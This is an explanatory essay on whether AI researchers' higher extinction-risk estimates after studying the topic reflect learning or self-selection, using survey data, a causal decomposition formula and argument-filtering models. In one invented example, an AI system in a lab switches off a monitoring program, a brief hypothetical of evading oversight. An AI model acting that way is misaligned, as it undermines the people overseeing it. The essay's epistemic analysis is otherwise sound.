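# Does studying a risk raise people's estimates of it, or do worried people choose to study it?

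## What the question is and why it is hard to answer

People who have studied a danger often give it a different probability from people who have not. Studying it may have changed their minds, or they may have studied it because they already thought differently about it. A one-off survey alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same result.

In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median answer was 9% among researchers who had thought about the matter "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little.

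A person's *risk estimate* is the probability they give to a stated harm. *Engagement* is how much they have thought about, read about or worked on a particular risk. The difference between 9% and 5% is an *engagement gap*. Grace and colleagues did not claim to know what caused this gap. They wrote that more thought presumably improves a prediction, but that people who think a lot about a danger may do so because it already concerns them.

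### What could produce the gap

At least six things could, and they do not exclude one another.

The simplest explanation is a *learning effect*, a change in a person's estimate caused by study itself. For example, someone might read the arguments for expecting trouble, find them stronger than expected, and raise their estimate from 5% to 9%. The change need not be upward. *Korean Consumers' Recognition of Risks Depending on the Provision of Safety Information*, a study of chemical products, cites earlier work on disaster rescue squads in which greater familiarity with a disaster went with a lower perception of its risk. Study can also make an estimate less accurate, for instance when the reading list is one-sided.

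*Entry selection* is the part of the gap that existed before anyone studied the risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard talk that Soares gave on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median attendee chose the 40–60% band for extinction or disempowerment, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Some of that difference has other sources, since attendees were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. But the people who choose to attend an evening lecture with that title are not a random sample. Selection can also lower estimates. People who expect a technology to end in disaster have a reason not to make a career of building it, and Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice may lower estimates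 among AI researchers.

*Exit selection* changes a group's average through departures. CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, reported that estimate from a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. One resignation barely changes a company's average. But if worried staff keep leaving and the unworried stay, the remaining staff will look calmer each year even if nobody changes their mind. A group that works on preventing a danger can become more worried on average, as members who stop believing in the danger find other jobs.

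*Response bias*, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not, could also create an engagement gap, but only if it affected engaged and less engaged researchers differently. Grace and colleagues offered participants $50. Suppose the money attracted people who had given the subject little thought, whatever their views, while among people who had thought about it, mainly the alarmed ones replied. The engaged respondents would then be more pessimistic than engaged researchers in general. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of strong response bias and found none, but the opinions of people who did not answer remain unknown.

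An *affiliation effect* is a difference in estimates associated with a person's employer, funder or professional community. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Safety researchers mostly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with a mean agreement of 1.57 on a five-point scale, while industry staff leaned toward accepting it, at 3.57. Only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The difference is also only an association. Colleagues and salaries may influence people's views, but employers may also hire people who already agree with them, in which case the affiliation effect is a form of entry selection.

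*Affect*, the quick feeling that something is good or bad, can directly guide how people judge a risk. Research reviewed in *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* links higher risk estimates both to a fearful temperament and to recent fear caused by an unrelated event. So a fearful temperament may lead someone to study a risk, and frightening material may raise the estimate of someone who was calm when they started.

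### A nervous flyer reads crash reports

Suppose a person who is afraid of flying puts the chance of dying on a given flight at 1 in 10,000, while a relaxed friend who never reads about crashes puts it at 1 in a million (the numbers are invented). The fearful person then reads accident reports, which show how many things had to go wrong at once in each accident and what airlines changed afterward. Their estimate falls to 1 in 100,000.

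Studying crashes cut one friend's estimate of the risk by a factor of ten, but that estimate started so high that it is still ten times the other friend's. Someone who surveyed the two friends now would get the higher number from the one who had studied crashes, and could wrongly conclude that studying them makes people more pessimistic.

Reading about plane crashes can both raise and lower a person's estimate of the risk. The facts may lower it, but the transcript of a cockpit's last minutes may leave a disturbing image that raises it, even if the reader knows the accident rate. Readers who are reassured by crash reports may lose interest and stop reading them. A poll of people who still follow crash investigations would then miss many of those who learned the most from them.

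The starting difference may also be limited to particular risks. In *What's the Risk?*, a study of fearful people, high worriers gave higher estimates than low worriers of their chance of encountering everyday triggers of fear, but the two groups gave similar estimates for encountering a spider or a snake. If that pattern holds more widely, a nervous flyer may not see danger everywhere. A researcher who measured general anxiety to rule out selection could then miss a difference in worry about the specific risk being studied.

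### What the surveys measure

Estimating a risk is different from worrying about it, and a questionnaire can ask about each separately. In *Predictors of perceived risk in first-degree relatives of patients with rheumatoid arthritis*, one item asked relatives how likely they thought they were to develop the disease, and another asked whether they agreed that they worried about getting it. Worry and perceived risk tend to rise together across many diseases, but not always. In *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing*, respondents who thought infection more probable worried slightly less, after the analysis controlled for their other perceptions. The proposed explanation is that people with more exposure to the virus had grown used to it.

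Because extinction is so large a harm, people can be very worried about it even if they think it unlikely. One person may worry a great deal about a 1% chance while another worries little about a 20% chance. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, they could not tell whether a respondent who chose "extreme" concern thought the scenario likely or just disastrous. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned, but that finding is based on agreement with statements such as whether researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks." It is evidence of a gap in attitudes, which may or may not reflect a gap in probability estimates. Policy preferences are an even less direct measure of those estimates. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported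 a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could hold that view, while one who puts it at 30% could reject it.

The choice of average matters too. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. If the most worried person answers 95% instead of 60%, the mean rises to 22.6% but the median stays at 5%.

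AI researchers' answers have the same lopsided shape. On the extinction question, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across all respondents, so "researchers say 5%" and "researchers say 16%" can both be accurate. A few near-certain pessimists among the engaged researchers could produce a gap in means between them and the less engaged. The gap between 9% and 5% is between medians, so a few extreme answers cannot have produced it, but the medians don't show how far apart the rest of the two groups' answers are.

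Engagement is harder to measure, and researchers usually ask people to rate their own. Grace and colleagues asked how much thought respondents had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines." A researcher who had thought for years about automation and jobs, but very little about extinction, could truthfully answer "a great deal." Kestin and Soares asked how much people had heard or read about the arguments for existential risk, on a scale from nothing at all to expert level, and warned that such ratings may not match what people know.

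Field came closer to measuring knowledge by asking about specific ideas. One was *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of it. But the respondents still graded themselves. A test with right and wrong answers would avoid that, though its designers would have to choose which subject to test. Safety researchers in Field's sample knew more than their peers about safety concepts and slightly less about standard machine-learning ones, so quizzes on the two subjects would identify different people as informed.

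### Two research traditions

Two fields are relevant to this question. When a researcher estimates a risk at 9%, people who study *risk perception* ask what led the researcher to that number, while people who practice *expert elicitation* ask what a decision-maker can do with it.

Risk-perception research grew out of disagreements between specialists and the public, above all over nuclear power, which many experts in the 1960s considered safe and much of the public came to fear. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) describes the field as the study of the judgments people make when asked to characterize and evaluate hazardous activities and technologies. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* recounts that some early theories treated perceived risk as a reasoned belief about how likely and how severe a harm is, separate from fear. Later work found that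 people's judgments depend in large part on how much dread a hazard inspires and how unfamiliar it is. Extinction by a new technology would seem to score high on both. This research is useful here because it can explain why two people judge a risk differently, and doing so doesn't require knowing which of them is right.

Expert elicitation needs experts' estimates to be right, or at least informative. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as asking experts for carefully reasoned judgments about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as a probability distribution rather than a single figure. Knol and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, recommend it when policymakers cannot wait for conclusive evidence. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), one such method, the Classical Model, was a key aid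 to decisions during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat that began in 1995, and officials have also used it for aviation safety and public health.

A mass survey of AI researchers is much less intensive than formal expert elicitation. The 2023 questionnaire covered dozens of topics and took the typical participant about 16 minutes. Formal elicitation has weaknesses too. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the available techniques and found little empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost any choice of method. Morgan cautions that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for doing the science. Morgan's related paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, adds the more basic worry that on some topics no experts know enough to make informed predictions. Whether AI extinction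 is one of those topics is disputed.

### What turns on the answer

Anyone who summarizes AI researchers' opinions has to decide how much weight to give each researcher. The 2023 survey is still used as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with it. If the gap between 9% and 5% comes from learning, the more engaged researchers know something the others do not, and a good summary should lean toward their figure. If the gap exists because people prone to worry choose to study the risk, their answers deserve no extra weight, since a tendency to worry is not evidence about AI.

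Real cases may be messier, because selection can be informative when the people who enter a field early are those who noticed real evidence early, and learning can mislead when everyone in the field learns from the same few books. Still, a reader who does not know which process dominates cannot tell whether to adjust the 5% up or down.

Such an argument would ordinarily be settled by seeing who turns out to be right. If a weather forecaster gives a 9% chance of rain on hundreds of days, anyone can check whether it rained on about 9% of them. Extinction offers no such series of cases, and nobody would survive it to check the forecasts. The main question in the 2023 survey also had no deadline, so the answer can never be settled as "no." Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a version with a 100-year limit, and the median answer was again 5%. If the century passes safely, someone who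 said 5% will have given that outcome a 95% chance, and someone who said 9% will have given it 91%. The evidence would favor the first over the second by only about 1.04 to 1.

Estimates of AI risk show little sign of converging. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from effectively zero to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, and notes that there is no "objective" probability to check them against. Researchers can test the same people on shorter-term questions whose answers will become known, but they still have to argue about whether skill at those questions carries over to estimating AI risk.

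## A model that separates learning from selection

Nobody can yet check whether 9% or 5% is closer to the truth. It is easier to find out why the two estimates differ, because that depends on people's opinions and not on the future of AI. Economists and statisticians face the same problem whenever people choose whether to take a course, a drug or a job, and they have a standard way of breaking down the difference between those who did and those who did not.

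*The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, introduces the selection problem with an example about hospitals. In a 2005 American health survey, people who had spent a night in a hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average (1 is excellent and 5 is poor), while those who hadn't rated theirs at 2.07. The gap is more likely to exist because sick people go to hospitals than because hospitals make people sicker. Patients may well come out healthier than they would have been without treatment.

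### The formula

Every person has two possible estimates of a risk, and a survey can only ever record one of them. Let Y₁ be the estimate a person would give after studying the risk, and Y₀ the estimate the same person would give at the same moment without having studied it. Let D = 1 for people who study the risk and D = 0 for people who do not. E[Y₀ | D = 1] then means the average of Y₀ among people who study. The engagement gap splits as follows:

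E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1] + (E[Y₀ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0])

The left side is the gap a survey finds between the engaged and the less engaged. On the right, E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1] is the learning effect, the average change that study caused in the people who studied. The part in parentheses is entry selection, the gap the same two groups would have had if nobody had studied.

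The equation is always true because it only subtracts E[Y₀ | D = 1] and adds it back. That quantity is the average estimate engaged people would have given if they had never engaged. Surveys can't measure it because those people did engage, so researchers have to estimate it indirectly.

The learning effect includes every way that studying a risk changes a person's estimate of it, whether through evidence, fear or pressure from new colleagues. A positive effect therefore doesn't show that studying the risk has made people's estimates more accurate.

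The split applies to means, but the 9% and 5% are medians. The same equation works with medians, but the learning term is then the change in the group's median, which may differ from the typical change among its members.

### A worked example

Imagine 1,000 researchers who have not yet studied a risk. Of these, 200 are worried and estimate the risk at 20%, and 800 are calm and estimate it at 5%. Then 60% of the worried researchers and 15% of the calm ones choose to study it. Those who study it are 120 worried and 120 calm researchers, with an average estimate of 12.5%. The other 760, of whom 80 are worried and 680 are calm, average about 6.6%. Even if studying the risk changes nobody's mind, a survey will find a gap of 5.9 percentage points between those who studied it and those who didn't.

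The starting average across all 1,000 was 8%. The engaged group is 4.5 points above that, and everyone else is 1.4 points below it because many of the worried have moved out of that group. The less engaged group's average is therefore too low to serve as a neutral baseline.

Now let study change the estimates of the people who take it up.

| Effect of study | Engaged | Less engaged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
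| None | 12.5% | 6.6% | 5.9 points |
| Raises estimates by 4 points | 16.5% | 6.6% | 9.9 points |
| Lowers estimates by 2 points | 10.5% | 6.6% | 3.9 points |

In the last row, everyone who studied the risk became less worried, but they are still more pessimistic on average than those who didn't study it. In this population, study would have to lower estimates by more than 5.9 points on average to reverse the gap.

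The philosophy of religion may be a real case of this kind. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, found that 61% of 139 specialists in the field were theists. In three earlier surveys, the figure for philosophers outside the field was between 12% and 24%. Among the specialists, 17 had gone from belief to nonbelief and only 13 from atheism or agnosticism to belief, which suggests that the gap does not come from the arguments for God's existence persuading people who know them well. About 44% of the specialists gave their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for choosing the field.

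The evidence is weak. Respondents were describing their own pasts, the difference between 17 and 13 is small, and the survey missed anyone who lost their faith and left the field. Still, conversions probably don't explain why most of these philosophers were believers, since slightly more of them had lost their faith than found it.

The table assumes that study changes everyone's estimate by the same amount, but the effect may differ from person to person. *Estimation of Causal Effects* treats such differences as a source of bias separate from different starting points. If study moved every estimate halfway toward 10%, worried researchers' estimates would fall from 20% to 15%, and calm researchers' estimates would rise from 5% to 7.5%. Half of the engaged group is worried, so its average would fall by 1.25 points. But if all 1,000 researchers studied the risk, their average would rise from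 8% to 9%, because most of them are calm.

So study lowers the average estimate of the people who choose it, but would raise the profession's average if everyone studied. Explaining the gap requires knowing the effect on those who chose to study, while predicting what AI researchers would think if they all did the reading requires knowing the effect on everyone.

### Three reasons to take up the subject

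The entry-selection term measures how much the two groups would differ without study, but not why. Bellemare (2016), in *'Metrics Monday*, summarizes a scheme by the economists Jeffrey Smith and Arthur Sweetman in which people take up a treatment when they expect to gain more from it than they give up. For someone deciding whether to study a risk, the gain depends on how likely the danger seems and how much they care about it. Three invented researchers illustrate how much this can vary.

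One researcher sees an AI system in her own lab switch off a monitoring program. She raises her estimate from 5% to 20% and starts reading about AI risk. This is selection on *information*. Another researcher has expected the worst from every new technology since childhood. He also says 20% and starts reading, but he does so because of his *temperament*. A third says 5%, like most of her colleagues, but she enters the field because of the *stakes*, since she cares a great deal about future generations and thinks a 5% chance of extinction is enough to justify devoting her career to it.

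Selection on stakes cannot by itself create a gap in risk estimates. If 24% of the worried and 24% of the calm took up the subject because they cared about the outcome, the engaged group would have 48 worried and 192 calm members. Its average estimate would be 8%, the same as everyone else's. The engaged might well differ from others in how concerned they are or which policies they favor. If caring about an outcome also makes people think it more probable, selection on stakes works much like selection on temperament.

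Temperament is a bias. De Cruz, following the philosopher Katia Vavova, defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as one that affected the belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. The anxious researcher would have said 20% even if AI were harmless, so his 20% is no evidence that AI is dangerous. Some philosophers think that people with different starting points can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. They might defend his estimate as reasonable for him, but it still gives nobody else a reason to change theirs.

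By contrast, the researcher who saw the monitoring program go off would have kept her estimate at 5% if the system had behaved properly. Anyone who discounts her new estimate because she was "already worried" before she began to study ignores evidence.

Selection on information can mislead in a less obvious way. Suppose ten researchers each notice something about a risk, five of them something alarming and five something reassuring, and only the alarmed five enter the field. All ten may have made sensible estimates from what they saw, but the field's average reflects only the alarming observations. The remedy is to collect the other five researchers' observations too, whereas selection on temperament calls for giving anxious researchers' estimates less weight.

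A worried entrant adds the same amount to the entry-selection term whether the worry came from a lab incident or from a nervous disposition. Asking people why they entered helps somewhat to separate these cases, but De Cruz warns that people do not notice everything that influences them, and that philosophers like to think of themselves as guided by argument, which is probably also true of AI researchers.

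### People who leave

A survey often reaches people years after they took up a subject, when some of those who started with them have left. Epidemiologists face the same problem in studies of dangerous work. They distinguish the *healthy worker hire effect*, in which employers tend to hire healthy people, from the *healthy worker survivor effect*, in which unhealthy people tend to leave. These correspond to entry and exit selection.

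In *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) followed 93,918 South Korean medical workers who used radiation. The men died at 44% of the rate expected from national figures, and the women at 53%. These low rates don't show that X-rays prolong life.

Comparing workers with each other, instead of with the public, deals with the hire effect. The survivor effect is harder to remove. People in poor health tend to stop working, which also stops them accumulating radiation, so the workers with high doses are partly those who were healthy enough to stay. In an ordinary analysis, men with more than a minimal dose died at 1.26 times the rate of other men, and the uncertainty range included no difference. With a method designed to account for workers leaving, the ratio was 2.55. For women, the correction lowered the ratio from 2.12 to 0.72, though both figures were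 very uncertain.

Exit can hide the effect of study in a similar way. Suppose that study lowers the estimates of half the worried and half the calm among the 240 engaged researchers by 4 points and leaves the others unchanged. The average estimate falls by 2 points, as in the last row of the table. The 120 reassured people then decide that the subject is not worth their time, move to other work, and count as less engaged. The 120 who remain average 12.5%, and the other 880 researchers average 6.8%. The gap is 5.7 points, almost what it would have been if study had no effect on anyone, so a survey of those still in the field would not show that half of the people who studied the risk became less worried.

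*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* compares the departure of a group's moderates to a physics technique that cools a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape. In one example, a mailing list shifted to the left after some members insulted its libertarians and most of the libertarians quit. The essay's examples are anecdotes, and it does not measure how common the process is.

Departures can also change the minds of those who remain, since they now hear fewer objections. People who discuss a question in a group typically end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned toward, a pattern called *group polarization*. Sunstein (2019) writes in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* that this pattern can grow stronger when people who dislike the group's direction leave. When discussion changes a member's beliefs, the change is part of that member's learning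 effect, while the loss of other members is exit selection, and both can happen in a field at once. Argument filtering, in which unconvinced people stop listening early, resembles exit but can happen before anyone has joined a field.

Sometimes the people who are alarmed by a risk leave. *Worker Learning and Compensating Differentials* describes workers who quit after learning on the job that the work is more dangerous than they had thought. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic over AI risk may fit that pattern.

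People leaving safety research can distort a survey, and how much depends on how the survey measures engagement. A poll of current safety researchers misses everyone who has left. Grace and colleagues asked how much thought people had given to the subject, so a former safety researcher who still published in AI could count as engaged. Departures are therefore a weaker explanation for the gap they found between more and less engaged respondents than they would be for a gap between safety researchers and everyone else.

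### What data could identify each term

The most direct way to measure entry selection is to ask people for their estimates before any of them has studied the risk, then see who goes on to study it. Asking everyone again later shows how much the entrants' estimates changed, but some of that change may have nothing to do with study. Suppose that over three years the entrants' estimates rise from 12.5% to 15.5%, and everyone else's from 6.6% to 9.6%. Both rise by 3 points, perhaps because of the news, so study apparently added nothing.

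Researchers who have followed economics students through their degrees face the same problem. The usual solution is to subtract the change among people who did not study the subject from the change among those who did. This works only if both groups would have changed equally had neither studied it. That assumption fails when people take up a subject because they are already becoming more alarmed each month.

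Kestin and Soares collected answers from the same 89 people before and after their Harvard event, which gives rough values for the formula. The attendees averaged 50.5% before the talk and 56.9% after it, and AI researchers in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The attendees' final average was 40.7 points higher than the researchers', but 34.3 of those points were already present before the talk and only 6.4 appeared during the evening.

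Entry selection may not account for all 34.3 points, even apart from the differences in wording and date between the two surveys. Of the 89 attendees, 42 said that they were experts or had already heard or read a great deal about the arguments, so earlier study may have raised some of their estimates before they arrived. The 6.4 points are also uncertain, because people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may feel some pressure to report a higher number.

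Random exposure removes entry selection. If a coin toss decides who studies a risk, those who study it and those who do not will be alike on average beforehand. *Selection Problem* shows that the term in parentheses is then zero and the remaining difference is the learning effect.

But a random sample includes people who wouldn't choose to study, and study may affect them differently. In the example where study moves everyone halfway toward 10%, an experiment on a random sample of the 1,000 researchers would find that study raises estimates by 1 point. Among those who choose to study, it lowers them by 1.25 points. To measure the effect on this group, an experimenter could offer a course with too few places and draw lots among the applicants. The difference between the winners' and losers' later estimates would show what the course does to people who want to take it, as long as the losers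 don't read the same material on their own. Subtracting that effect from the gap would leave entry selection, if the course were a fair substitute for what engaged people normally do. But most experiments last about an hour, and many engaged researchers have been thinking about AI risk for years.

When nobody can run a lottery, an outside event may partly substitute for one by making study easier or compulsory for people who did not ask for it. Suppose that one of two similar degree programs begins to require a course on AI risk. In that program 64% of students end up studying the subject, against 24% in the other, and the average estimate across the whole program is 1 point higher. If the requirement changed estimates only by making people study, the extra 40% of students account for the whole point, an average of 2.5 points each. Because the comparison covers all the students in each program,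 whether or not they studied the subject, it doesn't matter that worried students are more likely to choose it. The result applies only to students who studied because of the requirement.

A serious AI accident would push far more people into studying the risk than any course requirement, but it would be much less useful for separating learning from selection. It would also raise the estimates of people who never read about AI risk, so nobody could tell how much of the increase came from study.

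To measure exit selection, researchers have to track everyone who entered, including those who left. Lee and colleagues could do this because South Korea records deaths and cancers nationally, so a worker who quit in 2005 was still in the data in 2018. No registry records opinions, so researchers would have to find former safety researchers and persuade them to answer a survey, even though some had decided the subject was not worth their time.

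## Why most people who know the arguments may agree with them

People often defend an unusual belief by pointing out that nearly everyone who has studied the arguments for it is convinced. The economist Philip Trammell noticed that this agreement can arise even when the arguments are weak, because people who find the first ones unconvincing seldom study the rest. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, reproduced Trammell's account of this filtering and debated it with readers of the forum LessWrong.

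The process starts when someone comes across an uncommon claim. Trammell's examples are that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent, and that Sikhism is true. The person hears an opening argument, and its apparent strength is its true strength plus a random error. If it seems too weak, they drop the subject. Otherwise, they explain their remaining doubts to whoever is making the case, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and decide again whether to go on.

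Errors in judging the first argument average zero among everyone who hears it, but not among those who continue to the next. Suppose the first argument justifies an estimate of 10%, but half the people who hear it settle on 15% and the other half on 5%. If only the people at 15% read on, everyone who hears the next argument has overrated the first.

### A case with four steps

Suppose that the case for some claim has four steps, that believing the claim means accepting all four, and that each step convinces 70% of the people who hear it. Of 1,000 people who start, this many get through:

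| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |

Of the 343 people who heard the whole case, 240 (70%) believe the claim. If all 1,000 had to listen to the end, there would still be 240 believers, but they would make up only 24% of the people who knew the arguments. In this example, filtering raises the percentage only by keeping 657 unconvinced people out of the group that counts as well informed.

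Believers will also think that the skeptics they meet are making mistakes. If someone stopped at the second step, 70% of the people who heard that step reject their objection. So do all 343 people who heard the whole case, because they had to accept the second step to get that far. The same is true of everyone who stopped at the first or third step. In total, 657 of the 760 skeptics hold an objection that everyone who knows the full case rejects. Believers can therefore be right that most informed people reject nearly every skeptic's objection, even though three-quarters of all people would reject the claim after a full hearing.

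A particularly bad step early in an argument can reduce criticism of the later ones. Noosphere89 quotes a writer who goes by 1a3orn, who compares this to email scams whose implausible stories drive away everyone except the people likely to pay. If the second step in the example convinced only 30% of the people who heard it, 147 people would reach the fourth step and 44 of them would reject it, down from 103. The claim would be harder to believe, but fewer people would get far enough to criticize its last step.

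Real people don't hear arguments in a fixed order. One LessWrong reader suggested a looser model in which people sample all the arguments at different rates and eventually lose patience with the whole subject, but thought this would make little difference.

### Objections that nobody looked for

Trammell's filter removes people, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere added that selection also acts on arguments, because someone has to find and spread an argument before others can hear it. Sempere thought a small, intelligent community had put a great deal of time into the case that advanced AI is dangerous, and that no community had put as much into the case against. Sempere took the danger seriously, giving about a 10% chance of doom by 2070, but distrusted estimates as high as 80%.

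Someone patient enough to hear all four steps can judge the whole case for themselves, so Trammell's problem doesn't affect them. Sempere's problem still does, because even a person who reads everything will see a lopsided collection of arguments if nobody has worked out the best objection.

One of Sempere's fellow forecasters explained why good objections might be missing. A person whose first reaction is that the risk is below one in a million probably won't spend a career saying so. Believers could probably rebut the reasons such people would give on the spot, but the same people might do much better after working on their arguments for years.

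An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the groups most pessimistic about AI, disagreed in the comments. The employee argued that people had been debating AI risk for decades, and that a tenfold difference in effort matters much less in the search for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Machine-learning researchers, the employee added, also far outnumber the people who work on AI risk, and have money and status at stake in AI looking safe. Sempere replied that MIRI employed someone to communicate its views, while nobody had a paid job arguing that MIRI was wrong. The employee answered that MIRI had at first tried to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, changed its mind after examining its own assumptions, and later lost a major donor as a result.

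The essay *Argument Selection Bias* suggests asking why one side of a dispute puts in more effort. The imbalance is not much of a problem if people started out evenly divided and moved to one side because of the arguments they found, but it could be a serious one if they leaned that way from the start for other reasons. MIRI's history is reassuring in this respect, since its founders began with the opposite view. But this is one organization's account of its own origins, and people who joined after MIRI became known for pessimism may have already been worried.

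The same essay predicts a pattern in the arguments about contrarian claims, using September 11 conspiracy theories as its example. Most people want only a quick reason to dismiss such a claim, so the simple arguments mostly oppose it. The people who study the details are mainly believers, so the complicated arguments mostly support it. If AI risk has been a claim of this kind, a newcomer will read dismissals first and support later. Their estimate of the risk could then rise as they read, even if they had no initial leaning and never skipped an argument. This would be a real learning effect, though it wouldn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate.

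### Philosophers of religion

The philosophers of religion whom De Cruz studied know the arguments about God's existence better than other philosophers do, and are much more likely to believe in God. A 2020 survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), shows the same gap. Of the philosophers who answered, 19% accepted or leaned toward theism and 67% atheism. Among the philosophers of religion in that survey, 69.5% accepted or leaned toward theism, according to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*.

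De Cruz counted 17 conversions away from belief and 13 toward it, which seemed to rule out persuasion as the cause. But Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, pointed out that these numbers have to be compared with how many respondents were theists, because a large group can lose more members than a small one even if each member is less likely to leave.

De Cruz's figures allow a rough version of that correction. The survey included 85 theists, 11 of whom had once been nonbelievers, and 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 of whom had once been believers. So about 86 of these 118 respondents had started as believers, and 12 of those, or 14%, had lost their faith. About 32 had started as nonbelievers, and 11 of those, or 34%, had come to believe. The nonbelievers were more than twice as likely to switch, but there were so few of them that the number of believers barely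 changed, going from about 86 to 85.

De Cruz surveyed only specialists, and an atheist who found the standard arguments poor had little reason to specialize in them. This filtering alone could make the conversion rate look high, so the 34% does not mean that the arguments would convert a third of all atheists.

Prior belief also affects how strong an argument seems. De Cruz cites experiments in which theists responded more favorably to arguments for God's existence and atheists to arguments against it. In the four-step example, everyone had the same 70% chance of accepting each step. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 people are sympathetic and have a 90% chance of accepting each step, while the other half have a 50% chance. About 427 people hear the fourth step, and roughly 365 of them are sympathizers. Of the people who hear it, 84% are convinced. If everyone heard all four steps,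 only 36% of the 1,000 would be convinced.

De Cruz does not think specialists must doubt their views just because believers are more likely to enter the field. A Christian philosopher who took up the subject because of a religious upbringing may still reason well about it. De Cruz is more troubled that specialists have left a vast range of religious ideas unexplored, because their backgrounds made Christianity and scientific naturalism seem the only serious options. Sempere has a similar worry about AI, and in both cases people should be less confident because of the work that nobody has done.

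### What a careful reader can expect from study

A person's estimates are *calibrated* if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. A calibrated person can expect study to change their estimate of a risk, but not to raise it on average.

Suppose such a person puts a risk at 5% and is about to read a book on it. They think there is a 20% chance that the book will turn out to be alarming and raise their estimate to 17%, and an 80% chance that it will be reassuring and lower it to 2%. The average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each one is, is 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%, the estimate they already have. The rules of probability require this. If H is the harm and A is the event that the book is alarming, then

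P(H) = P(A) × P(H | A) + P(not A) × P(H | not A)

The left side is the person's estimate today, and the right side is the average of the estimates they might have tomorrow. Someone who expects to say 9% on average after reading the book has reason to say 9% now.

If studying a risk predictably raises people's mean estimate, their estimates were flawed before or after. The estimates may have started too low, or they may have ended too high because the material was one-sided and readers failed to allow for that. A capable advocate can produce good-sounding arguments for a false claim as well as a true one. Readers who allow for this should raise their estimates only if the arguments are better than they would expect from an advocate, and lower them if the arguments are worse.

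A rise in people's estimates suggests a mistake only if they could have predicted it. After the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, attendees' mean estimate was about 6 points higher. Anyone could have guessed which side the speaker would take, so perhaps the audience had started too low or did not discount what they heard enough. But the talk may also have been better than they had reason to expect. All 89 attendees heard the same talk, so their answers are one test of how a talk affects estimates, not 89 independent ones. If talk after talk raised the mean, it would be less plausible that the talks were all better than expected, and people who knew about the pattern ought to raise their estimates before going.

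Filtering can create a gap between readers and nonreaders without breaking this rule. Suppose 1,000 calibrated people start at 5% and each picks up different material, with the same odds as the book above. About 200 rise to 17% and keep reading. The other 800 fall to 2% and stop. A survey would find a 15-point gap between people who had read a lot and those who had read a little, although the average for all 1,000 was still 5%. The people who kept reading would truthfully say that reading had raised their estimates by 12 points, but nobody would ask the other 800, whose estimates had fallen by 3 points.

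The rule applies to the mean, but the median can move predictably even if everyone is calibrated. If ten people start at 5%, and seven rise to 6.5% while three fall to 1.5%, the mean stays at 5% but the median rises to 6.5%. Study could even raise the median of calibrated people from 5% to 9%, a rise as large as the gap among AI researchers. But if everyone started at 5% and 55% of them rose to 9%, the other 45% would have to fall to about 0.1%, which would leave them almost sure there was no danger. A survey that published the full spread of engaged researchers' answers, not just the median, could show whether nearly half of them give estimates that low.

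### How much the agreement of informed people is worth

People who already accept a claim can be more likely to study it, whether the claim is true or false. Nearly all biologists accept evolution, partly because few creationists become biologists, but this self-selection is not evidence against evolution.

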